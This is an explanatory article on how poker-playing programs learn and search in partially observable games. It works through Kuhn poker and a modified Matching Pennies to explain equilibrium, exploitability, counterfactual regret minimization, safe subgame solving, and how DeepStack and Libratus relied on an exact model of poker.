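# Learning from Experience or Searching with a Perfect Model: Poker and Other Partially Observable Games

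## What is a partially observable game, and what counts as a model of one?

In a partially observable game, a player must act without seeing everything that affects the result. Poker is an example, because each player holds cards that the others cannot see. So is Stratego, a board game in which each side arranges forty pieces whose identities are hidden from the opponent. Chess and Go are not partially observable, since both players see the whole board. Game theorists use the term "imperfect information", while researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour from rewards) tend to use "partial observability". In practice, the two terms cover the same games.

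Programs have learned to play such games well in two ways. Some play many hands, usually against copies of themselves, and gradually favour the actions that have worked best. Others start from an exact description of the game and use it to examine possible continuations before they act. Libratus and DeepStack, which beat professional players at two-player no-limit poker in the winter of 2016–17, both use the second method. Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues objected in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (2018) that these programs cannot learn directly from experience. How far this objection applies depends on what counts as a model of a game, which is easiest to see in a game small enough to write out in full.

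### Poker with three cards

Harold Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, cut poker down in 1950 to three cards and a single bet. Most authors now label the cards Jack, Queen and King, in rising order. Each of the two players puts one chip (the ante) into the pot and draws a card, and the third card stays face down. Player 1 then either checks, which means declining to bet, or bets one more chip. A player who faces a bet either folds, which gives up the ante, or calls by putting in a matching chip. Nobody may raise. The betting can run in only five ways:

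| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| checks | checks | | higher card wins 1 chip |
| checks | bets | folds | player 2 wins 1 chip |
| checks | bets | calls | higher card wins 2 chips |
| bets | folds | | player 1 wins 1 chip |
| bets | calls | | higher card wins 2 chips |

With six possible deals, that makes thirty possible plays.

A *history* is everything that has happened in one play up to some point, including chance events and hidden cards. Suppose player 1 draws the Queen, player 2 draws the Jack, and player 1 bets. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, uses this position to show how the same history looks to different observers. Player 2 sees a Jack and a bet, and cannot tell whether player 1 holds the Queen or the King. Those two histories make up player 2's *information set*, which is the set of all histories that a player cannot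 tell apart (some authors say "information state" or "infostate"). Player 1's information set is a different pair, in which player 2 holds either the Jack or the King. An onlooker who sees no cards knows only that player 1 has bet, so all six deals remain possible. Those six histories form the *public state*.

If one counts only the moments at which somebody has to act, Kuhn poker has 24 histories, 12 information sets and 4 public states.

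These definitions assume *perfect recall*, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or done. When player 1 checks and then faces a bet, player 1 still remembers the check and the card. The assumption is mostly harmless for computer players, but the theory depends on it. Schmid notes that without it, even deciding whether a game has an equilibrium becomes NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

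### Strategies, equilibrium and exploitability

Since players cannot act differently in situations that look the same to them, a *strategy* gives a probability for each legal action at each information set. In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets with two actions each, so six probabilities describe a complete strategy. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) defines a *best response* as a strategy that earns as much as possible against fixed opponents. When every player's strategy is a best response to the others, the strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

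Kuhn found all the equilibria of his game. Player 2 has only one equilibrium strategy: always bet or call with the King, bluff with the Jack one time in three after a check, and call with the Queen one time in three after a bet. Player 1 has many. Player 1 can open with a bet on the King with any probability *g*, as long as player 1 bluffs with the Jack with probability *g*/3 and calls with the Queen, after a check and a bet, with probability *g*/3 + 1/3. With any of these strategies, player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

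The bluffing rate of one in three is the rate that makes calling and folding equally good for player 1 with the Queen. When player 1 checks the Queen and player 2 bets, player 2 must hold the King or the Jack, which were equally likely before the bet. Player 2 always bets the King but bets the Jack only a third of the time, so the probabilities after the bet are 3/4 for the King and 1/4 for the Jack. A list like this, which gives a probability for each private hand a player might hold, is called a *range*. If player 1 calls, the expected result is 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1 chip, the same as folding. Calculating the range requires knowing player 2's strategy as well as the cards.

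Schmid explains that in a two-player *zero-sum* game, where one side wins what the other loses, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy and takes both seats in turn cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee disappears with three or more players, because each player may pick a strategy from a different equilibrium, and the combination need not be an equilibrium.

Programs rarely reach equilibrium exactly, so researchers measure how far short they fall. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much more a best-responding opponent wins against it than that opponent would win at equilibrium. Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, give a formula which, for a strategy π₂ of player 2, reads

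E(π₂) = u₁(BR, π₂) − u₁(π₁\*, π₂\*)

where u₁ is player 1's expected winnings, BR is player 1's best response to π₂, and the starred strategies are an equilibrium. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero only for an equilibrium strategy.

If player 2 never bluffs but otherwise follows Kuhn's solution, player 1's best response is to bet the King, and to check the Queen and fold it to any bet, because a bet now always means player 2 has the King. Player 1 then wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18, so player 2's strategy has an exploitability of 1/9. But against an opponent who plays one of Kuhn's equilibrium strategies, player 2 still wins an average of 1/18 per hand without bluffing. A match between two programs can therefore show no sign of a weakness. Srinivasan and colleagues report a related measure, NashConv, which adds up what each player could gain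 by deviating.

### The full-sized game

Libratus and DeepStack played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. "Heads-up" means two players, and "no-limit" means that a bet may be almost any size. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that researchers use. Each player starts every hand with 20,000 chips. Before the hand, one player puts in 50 chips, the "small blind", and the other puts in 100, the "big blind". Each then receives two private cards from a 52-card deck. There are four rounds of betting, one before any public cards appear and the others when three, four and five are on the table. A bet can be any whole number of chips up to all the player has left, but no smaller than the big blind or the last bet in the round. If neither player folds, the winner is the one who can make the better five-card hand from their own two cards and the five public ones.

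Two cards from a deck of 52 make 1,326 possible private hands. Once a player has seen their own cards, the opponent could hold any of 1,225 hands, compared with two in Kuhn poker. At the start of the hand, an onlooker who sees neither player's cards has 1,624,350 combinations to consider, compared with six in Kuhn poker. Players can also choose how much to bet, which makes the game far larger. Moravčík and colleagues count more than 10^160 decision points, compared with about 10^170 in Go. The "limit" version of the game, which fixes the size of each bet, has just under 10^14 decision points.

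Researchers measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb/hand. Folding every hand loses 750 mbb/hand, and as a rule of thumb a professional should aim to win at least 50. Nobody can compute exploitability exactly at this scale, and match results are a poor substitute. In an example from Moravčík and colleagues, the competition programs Slumbot and Act1 finished within 20 mbb/hand of each other when they played, but Act1 was 1,300 mbb/hand less exploitable in a test that probes for weaknesses.

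### Four kinds of access to a game

People use the word "model" for different things. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) classifies them by the queries a program may make. A program may be able to query any position in any order, or it may have to continue from wherever its last action led. A query may return every possible next position with its probability, or only a single sample. The paper reserves the word "model" for access in any order. Its framework covers one decision-maker with no opponent, so games need a further distinction between playing in a simulator and playing against a real opponent, which gives four levels of access.

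A *perfect model* is an exact description of a game's rules, chance probabilities, observations and payoffs, which a program can query at any position. In Kuhn poker, a program with a perfect model can list all thirty plays, give each deal a probability of 1/6, and compute what any strategy earns against any other. The figure of 1/9 for the cautious player comes from this kind of calculation. The program can also compute *regret*, which is how much better an action would have done than the strategy actually used. In Neller and Lanctot's example, a player loses a dollar by playing rock against paper. The player's regret is 1 for not having played paper, which would have tied, and 2 for not having played scissors, which would have won. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the family of methods from which both Libratus and DeepStack grew, reduces regret at every information set, and its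 basic form does this by visiting every possible play. A perfect model of hold'em is just as exact, but the game is so large that a program can enumerate only part of it at a time.

A *resettable simulator* plays the game forward from any chosen position but does not list the possibilities. A program can use it to compare actions from the same position. For example, it could set up the Queen against the Jack after a check and a bet, call, and record a win of 2 chips, then reset, fold, and record a loss of 1. By dealing from the start many times, it can also estimate that each deal comes up a sixth of the time. But the simulator does not provide the range. Someone has to decide whether to give player 2 the Jack or the King before each run, and the right proportions (one Jack to three Kings at equilibrium) depend on how player 2 plays.

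An *episode-only simulator* always starts from the deal and runs one complete play at a time. A program that calls with the Queen and loses 2 chips to the King cannot go back and fold. It has to wait for the situation to come round again, which in Kuhn poker takes no time at all: if both players follow equilibrium strategies in which player 1 always checks the Queen, player 1 faces a bet with it in two hands out of nine. In hold'em a particular pair of private hands recurs about once in 1.6 million deals, even before the public cards and the betting have multiplied the cases, so the program has to generalise from situations that merely resemble one another. It does keep some advantages over a human at a card table. In *self-play*, where a program plays against copies of itself, it can read both hands after every play and hold one side's strategy fixed while the other side learns. (Terms vary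 here. Moerland and colleagues call access "resettable" when a program can return only to the start, which is the episode-only case.)

In real play with no simulator, the program loses those advantages too. If it folds its Queen to a stranger's bet, it never learns whether the stranger was bluffing. *Model-Free Online Learning in Unknown Sequential Decision Making Problems and Games* (Farina and Sandholm, 2021) studies a case in which the program knows even less. It does not know the structure of the game and discovers each decision point only on reaching it. The opponent may react to anything the program tries, so the program cannot hold the opponent's behaviour fixed while it experiments. In Kuhn poker, it would begin without knowing that there are three cards, or that a check can lead to a second decision.

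A program with one level of access can imitate the levels below it. A program with exact probabilities can draw samples from them, and a program that can start anywhere can choose to start at the deal. Moerland and colleagues observe that higher levels are harder to obtain, with exact descriptions typically the hardest and real interaction available by definition.

*Model-free learning* means learning a strategy from sampled play, without enumerating or predicting the game's transitions. The term describes how the learner uses the game, so it can apply even when the rules are written down. A model-free poker program usually learns from an episode-only simulator that contains the complete rules of poker, but the program uses those rules only by playing.

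### Access in training and access in play

A program may have different access to a model of the game during training than during play. DeepStack needed a perfect model for both, because its networks learned from solved poker situations and it solves more of them as it plays.

Deep CFR, a version of CFR that stores its results in a neural network, needs a model only during training. According to *DREAM* (Steinberger, Lerer and Brown, 2020), it uses a perfect simulator to try several actions at the same decision point, which makes this a resettable simulator in the terms above. In the model-free setting, a program can sample only one action there, so its estimates are noisier. After training, Deep CFR chooses actions using its network, without a simulator.

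*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego. Ataraxos was trained by self-play on games that run from the opening setup. During a real game, it guesses the opponent's hidden pieces and plays out candidate moves from the current position, using a simulator its makers built to start from the middle of a game.

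Kubíček and Lisý's program learns its own model from complete simulated games during training. When it plays, it looks ahead with that model, without being given the rules or a simulator. So far the method covers only games without chance events, which excludes poker.

### The claim of 2018

In the introduction to a paper about learning algorithms, Srinivasan and colleagues object that Libratus and DeepStack "both required Poker-specific domain knowledge". They add that neither program was model-free, so both were "unable to learn directly from experience, without look-ahead search using a perfect model". The objection comes from within computer poker, since Michael Bowling is the last-named author of both this paper and the DeepStack paper.

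The sentence contains two complaints, and either could be true without the other. Poker-specific knowledge means expert choices that go beyond the rules. DeepStack, for example, sorts hands into 1,000 groups before passing them to its networks, and it considers only a few bet sizes. A program could have a perfect model without such knowledge, since a general-purpose algorithm can solve Kuhn poker given only the rules. A program could also learn purely from experience while using a poker expert's way of grouping hands. The complaints overlap if the rules themselves count as domain knowledge, as Kubíček and Lisý appear to assume. Every program with a perfect model would then use domain knowledge by definition, so it seems better to treat the rules as part of the model.

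The complaint about the model leaves open whether the program needs it during training or during play. Srinivasan and colleagues do not separate the two, and their own standard is strict. Their agents have no perfect description of the environment and learn only from their own experience, without explicitly modelling the environment or the other players. Deep CFR fails this standard during training, and Ataraxos fails it during play. Kubíček and Lisý's program also fails because it builds an explicit model of the game, even though it is never given the rules.

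## Why can a poker program not search the way a chess program does?

A chess program chooses a move by playing out possible continuations to some depth, estimating how good each final position is, and working backwards on the assumption that each side picks its best move. Schmid traces the method to 1950, when Alan Turing's chess algorithm looked two moves ahead. The method works because every chess position has a single value, the result if both sides play perfectly from there. A program can estimate that value once and use it wherever the position comes up.

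In poker, the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it, and on what the same player would have done with other cards. Suppose that player 2 in Kuhn poker holds the Jack, and that player 1 has checked and would have checked any card. Player 1 is then equally likely to hold the Queen or the King. If player 2 checks too, the Jack loses 1 chip. If player 2 bluffs, the King will call, and the result depends on the Queen:

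- If player 2 bluffs with the Jack less than one time in three, player 1 does best to fold the Queen. The bluff then wins 1 chip against the Queen and loses 2 against the King, an average of −1/2, which is better than checking.
- If player 2 bluffs more often than that, player 1 does best to call with the Queen. The bluff then loses 2 chips every time, which is worse than checking.

Player 2's plans for the King matter just as much. If player 2 never bet the King, any bet would mean player 2 held the Jack, so player 1 would always call with the Queen, and even a very rare bluff would lose 2 chips. Meta AI's *ReBeL* (2020), an article introducing a poker program of that name, likewise contrasts bluffing, which loses value the more a player does it, with a good chess move, which is good however often a player makes it.

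### Matching Pennies with a double prize

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses an even smaller game to show what goes wrong when a program searches as if it were playing chess. Player 2 secretly chooses Heads or Tails. Player 1 then chooses Heads or Tails and wins if the choices match, winning twice as much if both are Tails. The table shows what player 2 pays player 1.

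| | Player 1 chooses Heads | Player 1 chooses Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 chose Heads | 1 | 0 |
| Player 2 chose Tails | 0 | 2 |

At equilibrium, both players choose Heads with probability 2/3. When player 2 does this, player 1 earns an average of 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 from Heads and 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 from Tails. By the same calculation, player 2 pays 2/3 on average with either choice. The game is therefore worth 2/3 to player 1.

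Suppose player 2 now searches one move ahead, using equilibrium values for the positions after each choice. The positions after Heads and Tails are both worth 2/3 to player 1, so the search gives player 2 no reason to prefer a probability of 2/3 to any other. But if player 2 always chose Tails, player 1 would switch to Tails and collect 2 every time. The value of 2/3 is correct only while player 2 keeps to the equilibrium. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020), the ReBeL paper, describes the same failure in a version of rock-paper-scissors.

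Player 1 has a different problem, because searching requires a belief about what player 2 has already done. If player 1 assumes the equilibrium, in which player 2 chooses Heads with probability 2/3, every reply earns 2/3, so "always Heads" looks as good as any other. But an opponent who expects it can hold player 1 to 0 by always choosing Tails. A slightly different belief doesn't help. If player 1 puts the probability of Heads above 2/3, player 1's search will choose "always Heads" again, and if below, it will choose "always Tails", which earns 0 against an opponent who always chooses Heads.

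### Regret matching and CFR

A program therefore has to work out both players' strategies together, including the actions they would take in situations that have not come up. The usual method is CFR, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. The program plays both sides over many iterations. At every information set, it keeps a running total of the regret for each action and shifts its play towards the actions with the most regret.

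CFR begins by computing the *counterfactual value* of each action *a* at each information set *I*:

v(I, a) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) · u(h, a)

The sum is over the histories *h* in the information set. The weight π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to *h* if player *i* were trying to get there. u(h, a) is what player *i* wins on average by taking action *a* at *h* and then following the current strategy. The value is "counterfactual" because it leaves out player *i*'s probability of reaching the situation, so the program can improve its play even in situations that its current strategy avoids.

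Suppose player 1 again holds the Queen in Kuhn poker and faces a bet from a player 2 who follows the equilibrium. The history in which player 2 holds the King has weight 1/6, the probability of that deal, because player 2 always bets the King. The history in which player 2 holds the Jack has weight 1/18, because player 2 bets the Jack only a third of the time. Calling is worth 1/6 × (−2) + 1/18 × 2 = −2/9, and folding is worth the same.

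The regret for an action in one iteration is its counterfactual value minus the average value of the current strategy at that information set. The program adds this to the total R(I, a) and picks its next strategy by *regret matching*, which plays each action in proportion to its positive total regret:

σ(I, a) = R⁺(I, a) / Σ R⁺(I, b)

Here R⁺ is the total regret, or zero if the total is negative, and the sum runs over all the actions at the information set. If no action has positive regret, the program plays all the actions equally often.

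In the modified Matching Pennies, both players start by playing Heads half the time. For player 1, Heads is worth 1/2 and Tails is worth 1, while the current mixture earns 3/4. The regrets are −1/4 for Heads and +1/4 for Tails, so player 1 plays only Tails in the second iteration. Player 2 loses 1/2 with Heads and 1 with Tails, so player 2 switches to Heads. Player 1 now wins nothing but would have won 1 with Heads, so the regret for Heads rises by 1. The total regrets are then 3/4 for Heads and 1/4 for Tails, and player 1 plays Heads three-quarters of the time in the third iteration.

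| Iteration | Player 1's chance of Heads | Player 2's chance of Heads | Player 1's total regret afterwards (Heads, Tails) | Player 2's total regret afterwards (Heads, Tails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, −1/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/4, −9/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1 | 1, −1/2 | 1/4, −2 |

The strategies swing back and forth, and no single iteration need be close to equilibrium, but each player's *average strategy* over all the iterations approaches it. In longer games, the average weights each iteration by the player's own probability of reaching the information set. After three iterations, player 1's average is 5/12 Heads and player 2's is 5/6 Heads. Their exploitabilities are 1/4 and 1/6, for a total of 5/12, down from 1/2 at the start.

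That total is also the sum of the two players' highest regrets divided by the number of iterations: (1 + 1/4) / 3 = 5/12. Schmid proves that if each player's regret grows more slowly than the number of iterations, the average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. Zinkevich and colleagues showed that a player's regret over the whole game is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets, so CFR can treat each set independently.

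*Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) gives a bound on how fast regret can grow. For this tiny game, the bound guarantees a total exploitability of 0.01 only after 320,000 iterations, though CFR usually does much better than its bound. A variant called CFR+ resets negative regret totals to zero after each iteration. In ordinary CFR, player 2's regret of −9/4 for Tails keeps player 2 from trying Tails again until the seventh iteration. With the reset alone, player 2 would try it again in the fourth. The same paper describes a choice among three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000, where CFR+ needs 471,407 iterations to settle on the best action, while a variant that gives later iterations more weight needs 970.

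Ordinary CFR needs a perfect model because every iteration covers the whole game tree, passing down the probabilities of reaching each position and passing the values back up. Sampling versions follow only some of the plays in each iteration, but their estimates are noisier.

### Solving only the rest of the game

No-limit hold'em is too large for CFR to visit every play, so programs can compute a *blueprint*, a rough strategy for the whole game, usually by solving a simplified version with similar hands grouped together and only a few bet sizes. During a hand, they solve the rest of the game in more detail. In chess, that would be straightforward, because the rest of the game can be solved on its own.

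In poker, the best strategy in one part of the game can depend on what could have happened in other parts. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, demonstrate this with a game called Coin Toss. Player 1 sees how a coin has landed and can either sell it or play on. Selling earns 50 cents if the coin shows heads and loses 50 cents if it shows tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses how the coin landed, winning a dollar if right and losing a dollar if wrong. Player 2 should guess heads a quarter of the time. If the sale prices are swapped, player 2 should guess heads three-quarters of the time, even though the guessing part of the game is the same. A program that searched only that part could not determine which strategy was right.

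The simplest remedy is to assume that both players have followed the blueprint so far, compute how likely each hidden situation is, and solve the rest of the game from there. Researchers call this *unsafe* subgame solving. Suppose that, in the blueprint for Coin Toss, player 1 plays on with three-quarters of heads and half of tails. When player 1 plays on, heads has a probability of 60%, so player 2's solution is to guess heads every time. An opponent who notices this will sell heads, play on with tails and win an average of 75 cents. The opponent could have won only 50 cents against player 2's blueprint strategy, so solving the subgame has made player 2 worse off.

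### Letting the opponent stay out

Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, found a way to rule out such losses. The program adds one imaginary decision at the start of the subgame instead of assuming how the opponent reached it. For each private hand, the opponent may either enter the subgame or take a fixed payoff, equal to what the opponent could have won with that hand by playing a best response to the program's blueprint. Researchers call the enlarged subgame a *gadget game*. The program solves it, for example with CFR, and plays its own side's strategy from the solution.

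The opponent will enter the subgame with any hand that gets a higher payoff there than the fixed one. To avoid this, the program has to find a strategy that gives none of the opponent's hands more than it could get against the blueprint. Such a strategy always exists, because the blueprint itself is one.

In the modified Matching Pennies, suppose player 1's blueprint is to choose Heads half the time. Player 1 then wins an average of 1/2 if player 2 has chosen Heads and 1 if player 2 has chosen Tails. These are the payoffs for staying out. Let *q* be player 1's new probability of choosing Heads. To do no worse than before, player 1 needs *q* ≥ 1/2 against Heads and 2(1 − *q*) ≥ 1 against Tails, which means *q* ≤ 1/2. The only solution is *q* = 1/2, so the gadget game returns the blueprint unchanged, with its exploitability of 1/6. Player 1 avoids the mistake of always choosing Heads but gets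 no closer to the equilibrium of 2/3.

The method misses the improvement because it protects player 1's result against each of player 2's choices separately. Moving from 1/2 to 2/3 would raise player 1's winnings against Heads from 1/2 to 2/3 but lower them against Tails from 1 to 2/3. The trade is worthwhile because a sensible opponent facing the blueprint would not choose Tails. Brown and Sandholm call the amount an opponent loses by such a mistake a *gift*, and show that the program can safely give some of it back. Here the gift is the difference between 1 and 1/2. If player 1 lowers the staying-out payoff for Tails to 1/2 and then makes the smaller of the two improvements as large as possible, the answer is exactly 2/3. In a larger game, the program must also avoid giving back the same gift in several subgames at once.

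### What the guarantee covers

Burch and colleagues proved that a program which follows the blueprint up to the subgame, and the gadget solution inside it, is no more exploitable than the blueprint alone. The theorem has several conditions:

- The game has two players, is zero-sum, and has perfect recall.
- The subgame includes every history that either player might confuse with one already in it.
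- The payoffs for staying out are the opponent's best-response values against the blueprint.
- The program solves the gadget game to equilibrium.

Re-solving a subgame can make strategies more exploitable if the original strategy and the new solution are only approximate. When a program re-solves both players' strategies, their exploitability can rise by as much as (N − 1)ε_S + ε_R, where N is the number of information sets the two players have at the start of the subgame, ε_S is the exploitability of the original strategy, and ε_R is the error in solving the gadget game. In hold'em, N can reach 2,652 (1,326 private hands for each player), so the bound is very loose.

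The guarantee also compares the result only with the blueprint, so a program that starts with a bad strategy may keep most of it. In Coin Toss, player 2 can also forfeit, which is never a good idea. If the blueprint forfeits a quarter of the time, one valid solution of the gadget game still forfeits that often.

Brown and Sandholm measured how much these differences matter in a reduced form of no-limit hold'em. They made three blueprints by sorting the possible situations after the first three public cards (the flop) into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups, then solved the rest of the game from the flop without grouping hands. "Maxmargin" is a version of the gadget method that makes the smallest improvement against any opposing hand as large as possible. The figures show exploitability in mbb/hand:

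| Groups in the blueprint | Blueprint alone | Unsafe solving | Original gadget | Maxmargin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 283.7 | 65.6 | 179.6 | 134.7 |
| 2,000 | 165.2 | 38.2 | 101.7 | 77.9 |
| 30,000 | 41.4 | 396.8 | 23.1 | 19.5 |

Unsafe solving was by far the best of these methods with the two coarser blueprints, but with the finest it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable. Yet in a smaller version of the same game, it did better than every other method when the blueprint had 30,000 groups. It is hard to predict whether unsafe solving will help or hurt.

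Some of the gap comes from how programs choose among the solutions of a gadget game. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) points out that there are usually infinitely many solutions, which can perform very differently in the full game. If the opponent stays out with some hand, the program can play badly against that hand without changing the value of the gadget game. The paper's method therefore makes the opponent enter with every hand at least occasionally, in proportions taken from the blueprint. In tests on three small games, this cut exploitability by more than half in some cases. With the original gadget, the method performed about as well as unsafe solving and kept the guarantee.

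### Searching over beliefs

A subgame must cover far more than the player's own cards. Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker has bet, and player 2 holds the Jack. To predict what player 1 does with the King, player 2 has to consider that player 1 sees only the King and thinks player 2 might hold the Queen. If player 2 held the Queen, they would have to consider that player 1 might hold the Jack. Schmid shows that repeating this reasoning leads to a closed set of histories, meaning that neither player could confuse a history inside the set with one outside it. In Kuhn poker, this set is the whole public state.

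The program must also decide how it would play hands it knows it does not hold. The value of bluffing with the Jack depends on how often player 2 bets the King, so the program must choose a strategy for both cards even when it holds the Jack. Some newer methods search only part of the public state, but the gadget guarantee then applies only under extra conditions.

A public state does not have a value on its own, because the value depends on how likely each hand is. Brown and colleagues therefore use a *public belief state*, which combines the public information with a range for each player. They explain it with a game in which each player receives one card from a deck of 52 and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces how often they would take each action with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using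 the probabilities announced for the player's real card. Everyone can then update the probability of each card by Bayes' rule. The strategies and results are the same as in the original game, but no player has private information. A position in the modified game consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player might hold. A move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each action with each card.

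In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a single value, just as a chess position does. In the modified Matching Pennies, the belief state after player 2's choice is the probability *p* that player 2 chose Heads. Player 1 can earn an average of *p* by playing Heads or 2(1 − *p*) by playing Tails, so the belief state is worth the larger of the two. Player 2 minimizes this value by setting *p* to 2/3, which makes it 2/3. One-move search now finds the equilibrium, because the values it uses change with player 2's strategy.

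A belief state in hold'em needs only 2,652 probabilities, far fewer than the number of ways to deal both players' hands. But the probabilities can vary continuously, so a program cannot list the possible moves as it would in chess. Brown and colleagues' program, ReBeL, instead searches with CFR and uses a neural network to estimate values where the search stops.

Belief states do not solve player 1's problem, because in real play the opponent does not announce a strategy and the program has to guess the range. If player 1 assumes *p* = 2/3, every reply still looks equally good. A gadget game can address this, but Brown and colleagues write that no competitive program had relied on such safe methods throughout, because the extra constraints made play worse in practice. ReBeL instead runs CFR, stops at a random iteration, and bases its beliefs for the next search on that iteration's strategies.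 A single search may then return a strategy that would be easy to beat if the opponent could predict it. In the paper's version of rock-paper-scissors, for example, ReBeL may decide to play Rock for certain, which does no harm as long as it reaches that decision 40% of the time. If the value network is accurate enough, ReBeL's play is close to equilibrium on average.

Searching over beliefs becomes impractical when the players have little information in common. In Recon Chess, where players see only parts of the board, each public state covers so many possible positions that ReBeL's networks would need an unmanageably long list of probabilities. Even in poker, Meta AI notes, ReBeL needs the exact rules of the game.

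## How did DeepStack and Libratus use a perfect model of poker?

DeepStack and Libratus both re-solved part of the game while they played, using CFR and gadget games, which required an exact description of poker. DeepStack searched from the first bet onwards but usually stopped at the end of the current betting round, where a neural network estimated what the rest of the hand was worth. When Libratus searched, it always searched to the end of the hand. As *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains, this took too much computation in the first half of a hand, so Libratus played the first two betting rounds from a strategy it had computed in advance.

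### One decision by DeepStack

Suppose the flop is on the table and DeepStack has to act. According to Moravčík and colleagues, the program has kept only two lists from earlier in the hand:

- its own range, which gives the probability that it holds each private hand, judging only by how it has played
- a value for each private hand the opponent could hold, which limits how much the opponent should be able to win from here

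During a hand, DeepStack stores its own range and a list of the opponent's counterfactual values, one for each hand the opponent could hold. It doesn't store a strategy for the whole game or a range for the opponent. The counterfactual values are the opponent's payoffs for staying out of the gadget game.

The program first builds a tree of possible continuations. On the flop, it considers folding, calling, betting half the pot, betting the whole pot and going all-in (betting every remaining chip). It considers the same replies from the opponent, except the half-pot bet, and the tree continues until the betting round ends. Looking only a few actions ahead cuts the game from more than 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17, and leaving out most bet sizes cuts that to about 10^7.

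DeepStack then runs 1,000 iterations of CFR on this tree. Each iteration starts with the program's stored range and a trial range for the opponent, made up of the hands with which the opponent currently chooses to enter the gadget game. The program passes both ranges down the tree, multiplying the probability of each hand by the probability of the actions along the way. If a player folds, the size of the pot determines the payoff. If the betting round ends, DeepStack gives the network the public cards, the size of the pot and both ranges for every card that could come next, and the network returns a value for each hand that either player might hold. The program passes these values back up the tree and updates its regrets. It has to query the network again in every iteration because the values depend on the ranges, which change.

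After the last iteration, DeepStack averages the strategies from the second half of the run. It picks an action at random, using the probabilities for the hand it really holds, and throws the strategy away. It then updates its two lists as play continues:

- After its own action, it multiplies the probability of each hand by how often it would have taken that action with that hand, and rescales the results to add up to 1, which is how player 2's range in Kuhn poker becomes 3/4 King and 1/4 Jack after a bet. It replaces the opponent's values with those the search found for that action.
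- After a new public card, it removes the hands that contain the card, and takes the opponent's values for that card from the last search.
- After an action by the opponent, it changes nothing.

DeepStack can ignore the opponent's action when it updates its lists because the stored values already allow for the opponent's best choice. So if the opponent bets an amount that was not in the tree, DeepStack can build its next tree from the actual pot without rounding the bet to an amount that was.

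DeepStack searches slightly differently in the other betting rounds. Before the flop, 22,100 sets of three cards could come next. DeepStack uses an extra network to estimate their average value for the first 980 iterations, and evaluates all 22,100 only in the last 20. After the fourth public card, it searches through the final round, where it groups similar hands together. After the fifth card, it uses neither a network nor groups.

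Moravčík and colleagues prove that this kind of search can come as close to equilibrium as one likes. If the network's errors are smaller than ε and each search runs for T iterations, the exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The theorem does not cover the version that played against professionals, however, because that version considered only a few bet sizes. It also took the opponent's values from its own search, whereas the proof uses the values of a best response. The shortcut did better in preliminary tests on smaller games, but it has no theoretical justification.

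### Training on solved positions

Moravčík and colleagues trained DeepStack's networks on randomly generated positions, not on hands that the program had played. They computed the value of every private hand in each position and trained the networks to predict those values. They worked backwards from the end of the hand, so that each network could help to train the next.

| Network | Random positions | How the researchers computed the values |
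|---|---|---|
| After the fourth public card | 10 million | CFR to the end of the hand, with only pot-sized and all-in bets |
| After the flop | 1 million | DeepStack's own search, with the first network at its edge |
| Just before the flop | 10 million | average output of the second network over all 22,100 flops |

Each position consisted of a pot size, a range for each player and any public cards. The betting history was unnecessary because the pot and the ranges contain everything in it that affects the rest of the hand.

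The ranges had to include some that no sensible player would have, because CFR produces strange strategies before it reaches a good one. The researchers generated each range by sorting the possible hands by strength, splitting them into a weaker and a stronger half, and dividing the probability between the halves at random. They then repeated this within each half until every hand had a probability.

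On positions held back from training, the first network had an average error of 0.026 of the pot, measured by Huber loss. The flop network's error was 0.034 on new positions but only 0.008 on its training positions, which suggests that a million training positions were too few.

The paper's abstract describes this as learning "from self-play", which is true in the sense that CFR plays both sides while it solves a position. But a program that could only play hands starting from the deal could not have set up these positions or solved them.

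### Libratus's blueprint

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes Libratus as three modules. The first computes a blueprint, the second searches during play, and the third repairs the blueprint between sessions.

The blueprint is a strategy for a simplified game with about 10^12 decision points. Libratus treated every hand separately in the first two betting rounds but grouped similar hands in the last two. After the fourth public card, it sorted 55 million combinations of private and public cards into 2.5 million groups. After the fifth, it sorted 2.4 billion into 1.25 million groups. The simplified game also allowed only certain bet sizes.

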